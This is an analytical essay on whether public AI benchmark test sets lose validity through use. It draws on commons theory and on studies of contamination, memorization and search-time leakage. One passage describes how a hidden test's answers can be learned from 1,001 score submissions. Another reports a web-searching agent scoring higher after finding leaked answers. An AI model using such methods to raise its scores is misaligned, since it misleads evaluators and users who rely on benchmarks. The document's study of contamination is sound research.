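# Are AI benchmarks used up by use? Digital goods, subtractability and the erosion of public test sets

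## Test sets, digital goods and what subtractability means

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Many benchmarks use a public test set, a file of questions and answers that anyone can download. A million downloads leave the file unchanged, so the next person gets everything the first person got. But the scores that models earn on it may by then be less informative than they used to be, because models may have learned from the questions and developers may have tuned their work to them.

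Many economists and scholars of shared resources hold that any number of people can share a digital good, because a copy takes nothing from the original. A file that one person downloads is still there for everyone else, unlike a fish that one boat catches. Whether public test sets are an exception depends a good deal on what "taking something" means. The technical term is *subtractability*, the degree to which one person's use of a good reduces the benefits left for others. Many economists call this rivalry.

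### What a score is evidence of

Developers build a model by adjusting a program's internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large number of examples, such as text, images or computer code. These examples are called the training data. To find out how well the model works, someone then gives it a test set, which is a collection of questions or tasks. Each question or task, together with its answer or an automatic check of the answer, is an item. The score is usually the share of items the model gets right, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score.

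Almost nobody cares about a test's items for their own sake. People use the score to judge how well a model would do on unseen tasks of the same kind. For example, they use a test of a thousand school mathematics problems to judge performance on other school mathematics problems. Validity is how far a score supports the conclusion that people draw from it.

A test score estimates a model's ability from a sample of problems, much as an opinion poll estimates public opinion from a sample of people. If a model would solve a proportion *p* of all problems of the relevant kind, and the test's authors choose *n* of them without regard to that model, the score will be near *p*, with a typical error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For example, if the model would solve 60 percent of all such problems and the test has a thousand items, the score will fall between about 57 and 63 percent nineteen times in twenty.

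All of this assumes that the model has not learned the items themselves. A program that only stored the thousand questions and their answers would score 100 percent but fail on any new question. Partial memorization is harder to spot. If the model remembers a share *m* of the items and solves the rest at its usual rate *p*, its expected score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*. With *p* at 60 percent and *m* at 20 percent, that comes to 68 percent. A competitor that had memorized no items and had a true rate of 65 percent would rank below it, and a reader of the leaderboard could not detect the error from the two scores. Teachers face the same problem when an exam paper circulates the week before the exam, because the paper is undamaged but the marks are a much poorer measure of what students know.

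*Erosion* is the loss of validity that comes from publishing or using a test set, for instance when test questions end up in training data. It does not include a test becoming too easy because models have become more capable.

### Four kinds of goods

The idea of subtraction comes from "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954), in which the American economist Paul Samuelson described goods that everyone enjoys in common. Each person's consumption of such a good leads to "no subtraction from any other individual's consumption". A year later he gave national defense and an outdoor circus as examples, in a passage that KEI's *Social Goods* reproduces. Pickhardt (2006), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*, notes that economists conventionally treat the 1954 paper as the foundation of the modern theory of public goods, though they still disagree about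 fundamental parts of it.

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, an early opponent of Samuelson's definition, quoted it in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* to argue that no good could ever fit it. For example, a ring of defense bases around New York leaves fewer resources for defending San Francisco. Samuelson had replied to his critics that real goods are blends of the purely public and the purely private. Rothbard rejected this and held that A's consumption either reduces what B can consume or does not, with nothing in between. That is logically correct, but the reduction can be large or tiny, and most later work has treated subtraction as a matter of degree.

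The other attribute economists use is excludability, which is how easy it is to keep people from using a good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* says Richard Musgrave introduced it in 1959, and gives the example of a streetlight: the person who pays for it cannot stop a neighbor from seeing by it. In 1977 the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom combined the two attributes to define four kinds of goods, and treated each attribute as ranging from low to high. Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying how communities govern forests, fisheries and water. She and Charlotte Hess applied the scheme to information in an article, Hess and Ostrom (2003), *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, and a book, Hess and Ostrom (2007), *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*. The examples below are theirs.

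| | Low subtractability | High subtractability |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclusion difficult** | Public goods: a sunset | Common-pool resources: an irrigation system |
| **Exclusion easy** | Toll or club goods: a journal subscription | Private goods: a doughnut |

Common-pool resources are the troublesome category because outsiders are hard to keep away and every user leaves less for the rest. These are the conditions for the "tragedy of the commons", in which overuse ruins the resource. Hess and Ostrom also put libraries in this category, since readers of printed books have to take turns.

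A public test set looks like a public good, as a sunset is, but anyone who thinks that use erodes it is treating it as a common-pool resource, like an irrigation system. Goods can change type. Radio broadcasts were once a public good because nobody could easily stop people from tuning in, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that digital technology has changed that. Hess and Ostrom describe how new technologies can turn a public good into a common-pool resource by making it possible to capture what nobody could capture before, and they give the deep seas and the electromagnetic spectrum as examples. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (Rayamajhee and Paniagua, 2021) goes further and argues that a good has no fixed type, since its type depends on the institutions around it. If this is right, whether a test set is a public good depends on who is using it, for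 what, and under which rules.

### The claim about knowledge

The claim tested here comes from Hess and Ostrom's opening chapter in the 2007 book. They write that in fisheries "one person's use reduces the benefits available to another", whereas most types of knowledge have traditionally been "relatively nonsubtractive", and the more people share useful knowledge, the greater the common good. Their example is Einstein's theory of relativity, which one person can use without reducing anyone else's capacity to use it. A printed book about the theory, however, is a private good, like the doughnut.

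The words "most", "traditionally" and "relatively" leave room for exceptions to this claim. On the same page, the authors list "pollution and degradation" among the typical threats to a knowledge commons, their term for knowledge as a shared resource that people can mismanage. They also warn that the problems of physical commons may not apply to knowledge.

For test sets the important word is "benefits". Hess and Ostrom define subtraction by what other people can still get out of a resource, not by the number of copies. They are not entirely consistent about this. A few pages later in the book, subtraction is from "the available goods for others", and the 2003 article speaks of benefits on one page and of "the quantity available to others" on the next. The difference doesn't matter for fish, because fewer fish means less benefit, but copies of a file can multiply while what anyone can learn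 from a copy shrinks. A public test set is therefore nonsubtractive by definition if quantity is what counts, whereas if benefits count, whether it is subtractive is an empirical question.

The study of physical commons gives a good reason to define subtractability by benefits rather than quantity. McKean, in a table much like the Ostroms', lists "any environmental sink over time" as a common-pool good alongside forests and fisheries. A sink is something that absorbs waste, such as a river or a body of air. A factory that discharges waste into a river takes no water out and may even add liquid, but the next town downstream benefits less from the river. One could insist that the factory has used up a quantity of the river's capacity to absorb waste, but "quantity" would then be another word for benefit.

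Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder (2020) put the claim about digital goods more flatly. In *Digital commons*, they call such resources by and large non-rival and write, "There is no danger of overuse." In the same paragraph they name a danger of pollution, with vandalism and false facts in Wikipedia as examples. The two statements are compatible because reading an encyclopedia does not pollute it. The claim about overuse would not hold for any digital good that ordinary use pollutes.

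The economist Rufus Pollock raises a sharper objection to the whole comparison. In *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, he argues that knowledge commons differ from traditional ones in the underlying good. Seas, rivers and land are rival, but with knowledge, "when you learn something from me I've lost nothing", so destruction through overuse is "simply not possible". Pollock thinks the useful analogy is in how the goods are produced. When many people share the result of an effort, each is tempted to leave the effort to the others, like ten guards on night duty who all decide that one sleeping guard won't matter. He grants that Hess and Ostrom know the difference between rival and non-rival goods, and complains mainly about what they emphasize.

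Much of this is right, and it is a useful check on loose comparisons between digital goods and pastures. But the argument moves from what a good is made of to the benefits people get from it, which requires the further premise that the benefit of knowing something does not depend on who else knows it. That premise holds for relativity but not for a tip that a company's shares are underpriced. The person who passes on the tip still has it, but each new buyer who acts on it pushes up the price and leaves less to gain. So "not possible" is too strong for knowledge in general. Pollock's essay is about knowledge that people want for its own content, and it does not address whether a test set is more like relativity or the tip.

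### Exclusion, crowding and the cost of a copy

Three neighboring ideas are easy to confuse with subtractability, and arguments about test sets tend to slide between them.

Excludability is about who can use a good, and subtractability is about whether their use leaves less of it for others. Hess and Ostrom note that people can keep others from using an idea by keeping it secret, even though use would take nothing from the idea. Similarly, the keepers of a hidden test set withhold its items or answers from those they score. This moves the test down a row in the table, from difficult to easy exclusion, but not left to lower subtractability. If scoring models on a test wears it out, a hidden test may still wear out, perhaps more slowly. Publishing a test is almost irreversible, because the publisher can delete the file from its own site but cannot recall the copies.

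Congestion is loss through crowding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard case of a cinema, where one person's view suffers if another sits in front, and also that of a lighthouse, which serves every ship equally well until the sea becomes crowded. These losses are real subtractions, but they last only as long as the crowd does. A server that hosts a popular test set can suffer congestion too, with slow downloads on the day a new model comes out and normal service the day after. Erosion of the test set would last, because a model that has learned the answers retains them when traffic falls. A better physical comparison for erosion is a stock that people draw down and that does not grow back by itself.

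In *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, James Buchanan gives the orthodox account of a pure public good as one where "Additional consumers may be added at zero marginal cost", and calls that definition highly restrictive. Digital files come as close to meeting it as anything does. But marginal cost concerns only supply. Serving the millionth user may cost the host next to nothing and still make the file less useful to the other 999,999, just as the share tip is free to pass on but can lose value as it spreads. People who conclude that sharing is harmless because copying is free have usually assumed the premise that was missing from Pollock's argument, though for most files, most of the time, this causes no error.

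### Systems, units and rights of use

If using a test set depletes something, we should be able to say what. Hess and Ostrom's 2003 article helps by separating a resource system from the resource units that flow out of it. A groundwater basin is a system and its water is the units; in a fishery, the units are fish. When a court divides up the rights to a basin, each party receives a share of the flow, not of the basin itself. Sustainable use takes two sets of rules, one for who may reach the system and another for how much they may withdraw, when, and with what equipment. Using up units does not necessarily damage the system. A farmer can use up a day's water without hurting anyone, but on the Californian coast, where Ostrom did her early fieldwork, water producers pumped so much that seawater seeped into the basin and threatened its long-term use.

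Hess and Ostrom prefer to divide information into artifacts, facilities and ideas. An artifact is a nameable thing that carries ideas, such as an article, a database or a computer file. A facility, such as a library or the internet, stores artifacts and makes them available. Ideas are the intangible content. Many people can use a digital artifact at once, and in Hess and Ostrom's view, one person's use of an idea doesn't reduce what is available to others.

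A test set partly fits Hess and Ostrom's scheme of artifacts, facilities and ideas. The file is the artifact, the website that hosts it and runs the leaderboard is a facility, and the questions and answers are the ideas. None of these is diminished when somebody downloads the file. But people mostly use a test set to find out something about a model, and an informative score has no obvious place in the scheme. It looks more like a resource unit in the older sense, something the test set yields each time it is used. On that reading, the resource system is the test set's capacity to distinguish skill from memory. Erosion would mean that later scores carry less information than earlier ones, even though the file, the website and the questions stay the same. Hess and Ostrom did not design their scheme with tests in mind, but extending it this way makes clear where the loss would be.

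The same article distinguishes five rights to a shared resource, and the first two matter most here. *Access* is the right to enter an area and "enjoy nonsubtractive benefits", for example to hike or canoe. *Extraction* is the right to obtain resource units, for example to catch fish or divert water. Most visitors to a national park have access without extraction, since they may look at the trees but not take timber. The other rights are management, exclusion and alienation (the right to sell). People who post a test set for anyone to download typically keep some management rights, since they can correct a wrong answer in the next version, but they have given up the right of exclusion.

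Some uses of a test set seem to leave it intact for others, as a walk leaves a park intact. Reading the items to check their quality is one such use, and scoring a finished model and publishing the number may be another. Training on the items is more like felling the park's trees, even though the file is unchanged. Scoring twenty versions of a model and keeping the best falls somewhere in between, and it is not obvious on which side of the line it belongs. Park rangers can enforce the line because they can see logs being taken away. Downloading a public test set gives a user the right to use the items in either way, and the test's creators can't tell from the download which way the user will choose.

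### Goods that gain from use

Use can also improve a good. Let *b*(*n*) be the benefit each user gets when *n* people use the good. The good is subtractable if *b* falls as *n* grows. In Samuelson's pure case, *b* stays constant. A good is *anti-rival* if *b* rises, so that each additional user makes it worth more to existing users. Languages, file formats and telephone networks are anti-rival.

Writers on knowledge often move from calling it non-rival to calling it anti-rival without noting the change. Pollock introduces knowledge as a classic non-rival resource and a few lines later likens it to "magical food from a fairytale" that increases as people eat it. Hess and Ostrom similarly move from knowledge that is relatively nonsubtractive to a common good that grows with sharing. Evidence that new users do no harm is enough to show non-rivalry, but anti-rivalry also requires evidence that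 they add something.

Use can also increase one benefit of a good while reducing another. As slang spreads, it becomes more useful for talking to people but less useful for telling who belongs to the group. Similarly, a test score is easier to interpret when many other models have been scored on the same test, so that benefit should rise with use, and may well do so while the validity of each score is falling.

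## The argument that a public test set can be used up

Since downloading a test set leaves the file intact, anything that runs out must be something people obtain by means of the file. The argument that this happens has four premises:

1. What people want from a test set is valid scores, not the file.
2. A score is valid only if the test's items did not shape the model that earned it.
3. Publishing or using a test set causes its items to shape later models.
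4. The resulting loss falls on other people as well as on whoever caused it.

If all four are true, using a public test set reduces the benefit left for others. That makes the benefit subtractable, even though the file is not and anyone can still download a perfect copy.

Premises 1 and 2 are mainly conceptual, because they concern what a test is for. Premises 3 and 4 concern what happens to models and who is worse off as a result, so they need evidence. Someone could therefore accept premises 1 and 2 for every test and still deny that any test has been used up.

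### How much each premise claims

People usually want valid scores from a test set, but a teacher who needs arithmetic problems for Monday's lesson gets as much from an old set as from a new one. For the usual case, Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat scores as public signals of a model's hidden quality, and validity as a "depletable" input that determines how precise those signals are. A test can lose validity only if it had some to begin with. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks, and only 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

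Premise 2, that the items must not have shaped the model, is slightly too strong. Even if they have, the model's score may still be accurate, since a model can be trained on a question without learning anything from it. But exposure removes the reason for trusting the score. Some kinds of preparation are also harmless. A model that practices on other school mathematics problems should get better at unseen ones, and its score ought to rise. The problem arises when something raises the score on the test's own items by more than it raises performance on unseen tasks.

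In principle, anyone who knew the share *m* of the items that a model had memorized could correct for this by using its score *s* to calculate its success rate on the rest, *p* = (*s* − *m*)/(1 − *m*). But outsiders seldom know *m*, and even a perfect correction does not restore the test's precision. Only (1 − *m*)*n* of a test's *n* items still provide information about skill, so the typical error grows to √(*p*(1 − *p*)/((1 − *m*)*n*)). In this simple case, the number of items the model has not memorized measures how much of the test is left. If a model has memorized 200 items of a thousand-item test, the test is as precise as a fresh one with 800 items, and if it has memorized 990, the test is as precise as a fresh one with ten.

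In Esposito and Zhang's model, each test item's power to distinguish between AI models is φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*), where θ is the item's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the best models. The function φ peaks when θ = *c*, because an item that every model solves, or that none does, cannot distinguish between them. The term *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become to models or their developers. At *z* = 1 the item contributes nothing, whatever its difficulty. Only (1 − *z*) represents erosion. Because φ also shrinks when honest progress makes an item too easy, a fall in validity in this model does not by itself show that the test has been used up.

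Premise 3 is a causal claim that may hold for one test and fail for another. Test items can get into training data, or scores can guide developers' choices, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. *OpenML*, a review of ten years of research with a platform for sharing datasets and experiments, illustrates the difference. It predicts that models that can memorize public datasets will become a significant problem for research. It also warns that repeatedly reusing the same datasets might lead to adaptive overfitting, where scores are inflated because earlier scores guided later choices, but its authors were not aware of any documented case of this.

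Whether the loss falls on others depends on what they want to know. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 188 pairings of a public model with a benchmark. The audit found contamination that affected models unequally, which can distort a ranking, in only 3 of them. Contamination mostly raised all the models' scores together. This badly misleads a hospital that wants to know whether a model is accurate enough to use, but a buyer choosing between two models may lose little. The audit tends to miss deliberate contamination and contamination in models that reason at length before answering, so the true number could be higher than 3.

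Contamination makes a test less useful to the buyer even when it affects every model equally. If every model remembers the same share *m* of the items, the gap between any two scores is multiplied by (1 − *m*). A true difference of five points appears as four when *m* is 20 percent and as two and a half when it is 50 percent. The order stays the same on average, but chance can more easily reverse it.

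### Reading, scoring and training

"Using" a test set can mean reading or downloading its items, training a model on them, or asking for a score. The argument is much weaker if it does not distinguish between these uses.

Reading a test item does no harm unless the reader posts the answer online or later builds models with the question in mind. Training on the items changes the model directly. Scoring a finished model once does not change it, but if the developer then changes the model in response to the score, the items have influenced it, though only through that one number.

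Publishing a test can erode it even if nobody runs it. Suppose a graduate student posts five hundred chemistry questions with answers on a personal website, where they go unnoticed. A web crawler, a program that copies pages in bulk, collects the site, and a developer trains a model on the crawled pages. When somebody finds the test two years later and runs it for the first time, the model may already have learned the answers, even though the developer did not cheat and had never heard of the test. Bean and colleagues likewise say that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Making a test set public is often enough to start its decline, whereas opening a pasture to everyone does not use up any grass.

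Scoring can also erode a test that nobody outside has read. Suppose the keeper of a true-or-false test with a thousand items keeps the questions secret and tells developers only how many answers were right. A developer submits "true" for every item and notes the total, then changes only the first answer to "false". If the total rises, the correct answer is "false", and if it falls, the correct answer is "true". By repeating this for each item, the developer learns every answer after 1,001 submissions without seeing any of the questions. Few developers would do this on purpose, but one who repeatedly adjusts a model and keeps the version that scores best is also using scores to learn about the answers, more slowly and perhaps without realizing it.

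*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a recent attempt to apply Elinor Ostrom's ideas to AI, describes benchmarks and software libraries as non-rival in use, since anyone can download one without diminishing it for others, but "subtractable in maintenance". The paper's reason is that an unmaintained benchmark becomes contaminated as developers train models on its test data. But training on the data is a use, and it is this use that causes the contamination, not the lack of maintenance, though maintenance may repair the damage. A neglected software library decays whether or not anyone uses it, because the programs around it change, whereas a benchmark that nobody used for ten years would not become contaminated. It would be more accurate to call a benchmark non-rival when people download it but subtractable when they train models on it.

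### Hard cases

Suppose there were only one AI developer, which wrote its own test and kept the scores private. If it trained a model on the items, it could no longer use them to measure that model's ability. This would use something up but take nothing from anyone else, so premise 4 would fail and the test would not be subtractable. Depletion and rivalry usually occur together because most resources have several users, but a hermit can deplete a woodpile without any rivals. Hess and Ostrom recount that the economists H. Scott Gordon and Anthony Scott, writing about fisheries in the 1950s, considered only one remedy for overfishing, ownership by a single firm or by the government. A sole owner can still deplete a fishery but bears the whole loss, and a lone developer would similarly have good reason to set some items aside. If customers started choosing products by the scores, however, the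 loss would again fall on others, even with only one developer.

A model whose training text predates the test raises a different difficulty. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe language models trained on English text published before 1931. They gave such models HumanEval, a public test of Python programming, along with a few sample programs to learn from. The models solved only one-line problems and small variations on the samples. The result is poor, but the models are unlikely to have memorized the answers they got right. For them, HumanEval is about as fresh as when it was written, no matter how many newer models have learned the answers.

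So erosion is relative to a model, and the same test set can be worn out for one model and fresh for another. Esposito and Zhang's exposure term *z* would need a separate value for each model as well as for each item. By contrast, a fish that one boat has caught is gone for every boat. In principle erosion is reversible, since a developer who started again without the items, and without any choices based on earlier scores, would have a fresh test. In practice that is difficult. Levine and colleagues filtered their training text for anachronisms, yet the model still contained information about the New Deal and the United Nations. Most people also want scores for the newest models, which are the most exposed. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) scores models on how well they predict recently published text, and it has to refresh its texts regularly because new models may be trained on the old ones.

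A person who only reads the leaderboard benefits from the test set without wearing it out. A valid score is close to a pure public good, since a million people can read it and learn as much as the first. The exception is a reader who builds models. Bean and colleagues point out that when many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark, the techniques that emerge will be specifically suited to it. A developer who adopts a method because it topped the leaderboard lets the test influence a new model, even without downloading or running the test.

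The argument does not extend to digital goods in general. Premise 2 has no counterpart for a dictionary used as a reference, because the dictionary's usefulness does not depend on its readers being ignorant of its contents. Looking up "sonnet" leaves the definition as accurate as before, and a model that has learned the whole dictionary has learned something true about English. Memorization does, however, make the same dictionary less useful as a source of test words. If a spelling bee draws its words from it, the contest becomes a worse test of who can spell an unfamiliar word as more contestants memorize the dictionary.

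### Exam papers, passwords and stock-market signals

Other kinds of information also lose value as they spread, but in different ways. A leaked exam paper is most like an exposed test set, because it loses its value only for candidates who have seen it, and an examiner could still give it to a class in another country. A password also depends on other people not knowing it, but its owner can use it repeatedly without weakening it. It loses its value all at once, when the wrong person learns it, and is easy to replace. A test set can lose validity gradually and through ordinary use, and in this respect it is more like a trading signal than a password.

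In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) measured how much less profitable trading signals become after publication. They collected 97 characteristics of companies and their shares that 80 studies had linked to later returns. In most cases, they built a hypothetical portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest. They then compared its monthly returns over three periods: the one the original study had analyzed, the gap between the end of those data and publication (56 months on average), and the time from publication to as late as 2013. Patterns that were only flukes should fade as soon as the original data end, whereas most investors cannot react to a study until they know of it.

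The average portfolio earned 0.582 percent a month in the original periods. Returns were 26 percent lower in the gap and 58 percent lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the difference, 32 percent of the original return, to investors who learned of the pattern from the research and traded on it. They consider this a lower bound, because some traders probably knew of the findings before publication and caused part of the earlier fall. They could rule out both that the returns had disappeared completely and that they had not changed. When they removed effects common to all the portfolios in a given month, such as a general fall in trading costs, returns still fell 53 percent after publication. Trading in the affected shares also increased after publication, as one would expect if investors were acting on the research.

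Other finance research only partly supports this account. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) also treats the 26 percent as an upper limit on the role of flukes, and attributes the later decay to real changes in returns. But *Anomalies across the globe*, a study of 241 such patterns in 39 stock markets, found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Investors elsewhere could presumably read the same journals, so publication alone does not seem to be enough to cause the decline. The study suggests that barriers to trading keep some markets separate. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) finds that investors seem to learn about mispriced shares from publications, but not about risk. If a share pays more because it is riskier, publicizing the pattern need not remove the extra return.

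The finance results are mainly a reason to avoid all-or-nothing claims about test sets. Publishing information can destroy part of its value and still leave a good deal, and the size of the loss depends on who can act on the information. The mechanisms also differ, because traders reduce a signal's value for everyone by moving the market price, whereas developers reduce a test's value only for the models that its items have influenced.

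Scientific datasets offer a parallel, because each new analysis of the same data can measurably raise the chance of a false finding. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (2020), by Thompson, Wright and colleagues, examines this problem in public data used by many researchers. Researchers commonly accept a finding if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5 percent of the time. When Thompson and colleagues simulated 100 such tests on data containing no real patterns, at least one false finding turned up almost every time. They argue that the problem is the same whether one person runs all the tests in a day or a hundred people run one each over several years, since otherwise a researcher could avoid it by waiting or by asking friends to help.

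One remedy that Thompson and colleagues examine gives the dataset a fixed allowance of 0.05 for false findings and lets each new test spend half of what remains. The first test may then use a threshold of 0.025, the second 0.0125 and the tenth only about 0.00005. The tenth researcher has the same data as the first, but earlier tests have spent nearly all of the allowance. The comparison with a resource that gets used up has limits, because Thompson and colleagues leave room for a new allowance when a researcher can justify treating a question as distinct from earlier ones.

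### Is it pollution rather than consumption?

One objection is that public test sets are damaged rather than consumed. Someone who eats a fish benefits by using it up, while a factory that pollutes a river does harm as a side effect of something else. Training on test items looks more like pollution, or plain cheating, than like eating a fish. If so, it is still true that digital goods cannot be overused, although test sets can be misused.

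Hess and Ostrom's own framework does not draw the line there, since their 2003 article lists "congestion, overuse, pollution, and potential destruction" together as problems of common-pool resources. The word "abuse" also does not fit every case, such as that of the developer whose crawler picked up the chemistry questions. Many people think a benchmark is for scoring a model, improving it and scoring it again, so if that wears out the test, the damage comes from normal use.

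The objection is still right that "used up" would be a misleading description if training on the items were the only cause of erosion. People could then stop the erosion by keeping the items out of training data, and everyone could go on downloading and scoring as much as they liked. The case for calling erosion consumption is strongest for repeated scoring, because the same act benefits the user and damages the test set. However, *OpenML* reported no known documented case of that kind of erosion. So the pollution objection does not refute the four premises, but it makes the comparison with fishing depend heavily on whether repeated scoring does much harm.

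### Is only a relation lost?

A more philosophical objection is that the test set itself does not change. A father becomes shorter than his daughter when she grows, though he has not shrunk. Similarly, a test becomes less informative about a model because the model has changed. The loss is in the relation between the file and the model, while the claim that digital goods can be shared without loss applies only to the file.

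This description is correct, and the case of the pre-1931 models supports it. A test set also differs from the polluted river in this respect, because the factory changes the water chemically, while using a test set leaves its text exactly the same. Hess and Ostrom's point that using an idea takes nothing from it holds even for test questions that every model has memorized.

But most benefits depend on how a good relates to something else. A map is useful because it matches the ground, and a tip about an underpriced share is useful because the current price is too low. If changes in such relations did not count, the tip would be as good after everyone had acted on it as before. In the chapter on public goods at Econlib, the economist James Buchanan distinguishes the unit that a community supplies from the units that people consume. Two households may share one fire station, equally available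 to both, but the nearer household gets better protection. Similarly, one test set can provide a sound measurement of one model and a worthless measurement of another, although here the inequality can come from earlier use rather than distance.

Buchanan's distinction also helps the objector. Buchanan argues that the theory of public goods makes sense only if people count the units supplied, and by that count a public test set remains a public good however many models have memorized it. Anyone who means only that a file can be copied without limit can therefore accept all four premises. The premises conflict with the further claim that unlimited copies mean undiminished benefits.

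## Contamination: test questions that end up in training data

Premise 3 of the argument is that publishing or using a test set causes its items to shape later models. This can happen most directly through contamination, which means that a model's training data includes test items, their answers or close variants, or that the model can look them up during the test. Contamination is common, but its effect on scores ranges from nothing measurable to more than 50 percentage points, depending on how often an item appeared in training, how late it appeared, and whether the model could have solved it anyway.

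### How test items reach a model

Test questions usually enter training data through web crawls, as with the chemistry questions that a crawler picked up from a student's website. Leaving the test's own web page out of the crawl does little once other people have copied the test. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how new benchmarks quickly spread to code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. Requiring users to register does not stop this either, because anyone who has registered can upload a copy that others can use without registering (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025, *Search-Time Data Contamination*).

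Developers usually try to filter out test items, but their filters miss some. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers had reported its performance. The developers have since corrected the error.

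Contamination can predate the test, because many test authors build items from public material, such as medical exams or records of fixed software bugs. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) reports that the 2,294 items in SWE-bench, a programming test, were selected from about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 public projects. If a model was trained on those projects, its training data may have included a solution before anyone turned it into a test item.

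Training data can improve a model's performance on a test even if it does not contain the test questions. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on articles, blog posts and other documents about invented events, mixed into ordinary web text at a rate of 5 percent. The models became better at answering questions about the events, though some of the improvement may have come from learning what the invented material was generally like. Varied documents helped more than bare lists of the same facts.

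Contamination from older source material is a problem for a test, but it is not evidence for premise 3. Programmers fixed the bugs before the test existed. If models had already learned those fixes, the test was already less valid when it came out, so neither its publication nor its use caused that loss of validity.

Reworded test items are harder to filter out than copies. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that restated a test item in different words or revealed the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one for every item in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76 percent of the items in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. They searched all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training but only 1 percent of the data from the main stage. Much of this overlap is probably unintentional, since many people have written exercises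 on common tasks such as flattening a nested list. But developers now also produce rewordings in bulk by using one model to rewrite text for training another.

Testing a model can also expose the questions. To score a model that runs on a company's servers, a tester has to send the questions there, and the company could keep them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, thought that companies typically do not train on such data, but they held back a few problems in case it leaked. When a model searches the web during a test, its search queries can also become public. A passage from the AI developer Anthropic, reproduced in a forum thread titled *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, describes online shops that automatically turn search queries into lasting web pages, even when they sell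 nothing that matches. The essay *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?* argues that such traces build up with each run, perhaps irreversibly. This is a conjecture, and a query usually reveals part of the question rather than the answer. But if the essay is right, scoring one model makes the test slightly worse for the next, so scoring resembles catching a fish from a shared stock much more closely than training on the items does.

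### The question, the answer and close variants

Seeing a question helps an AI agent much less than seeing its answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed an agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, as it searched the web while taking six medical tests, and recorded its provisional answers before and after it came across leaked material. On one test, MedMCQA, its accuracy rose from 14 to 26 percent after it found a page containing the question or its source, and from 19 to 79 percent after it found a page that also gave the answer. The "before" figures are too low, because Wang and colleagues counted a missing provisional answer as wrong. Accuracy fell after search results that only pointed to sites hosting such tests.

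The evidence on close variants is less consistent. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch and added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, to their training data. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to the models' scores, but around 100 copies raised them sharply. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed only the numbers, accuracy fell back to roughly zero, so the models had memorized solutions without learning any mathematics they could use on other problems.

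Spiesberger and colleagues got a very different result with a version of Olmo 3 that was much larger than those models and could already solve many of the problems. They trained it on variants of half the items in a reasoning test called MuSR. Accuracy rose from 66 percent to about 86 percent on those items, and by just as much on the other half, whose variants were not in the training data. Training on other texts about similar subjects barely changed the score. But training on variants of the ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and one kind of variant made the model worse.

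These findings are compatible if a model needs some competence before it can learn a general lesson from an item. Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model had 344 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), while the Olmo model had 7 billion. The MuSR result also means that the simple formula for partial memorization can miss part of the effect, because it assumes a model gains only on the items it remembers. Whether a gain on unpracticed items makes a score misleading depends on how broad an ability people take the test to measure. Spiesberger and colleagues saw no improvement on a related test of detective stories, but the model scored close to chance on that test before and after.

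### Repetition and model size

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured how the gain depends on the number of exposures. They pooled questions from seven common benchmarks, kept 10,000 of them out of the training data, and scattered others through it at random with their answers. Some questions appeared 4 times and others up to 144 times. Because the same model answered both the exposed and the unexposed questions, the gap between them measured the effect of exposure. The percentages of correct answers were:

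| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Including four copies of each test question in the training data raised accuracy by about 6 points for the smallest model and nearly 16 for the largest. In preliminary trials, a single copy often changed accuracy by only one or two points, too little to measure reliably. Ten thousand questions, each inserted once, would make up only about 0.003 percent of the 774-million-parameter model's training data.

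These models trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter, a ratio that researchers call "Chinchilla" after an earlier model. Many recent models train on far more, and the ratio for Llama 3 70B was more than ten times as high. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on twice the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 points, but they had no detectable effect at fifteen times the Chinchilla amount.

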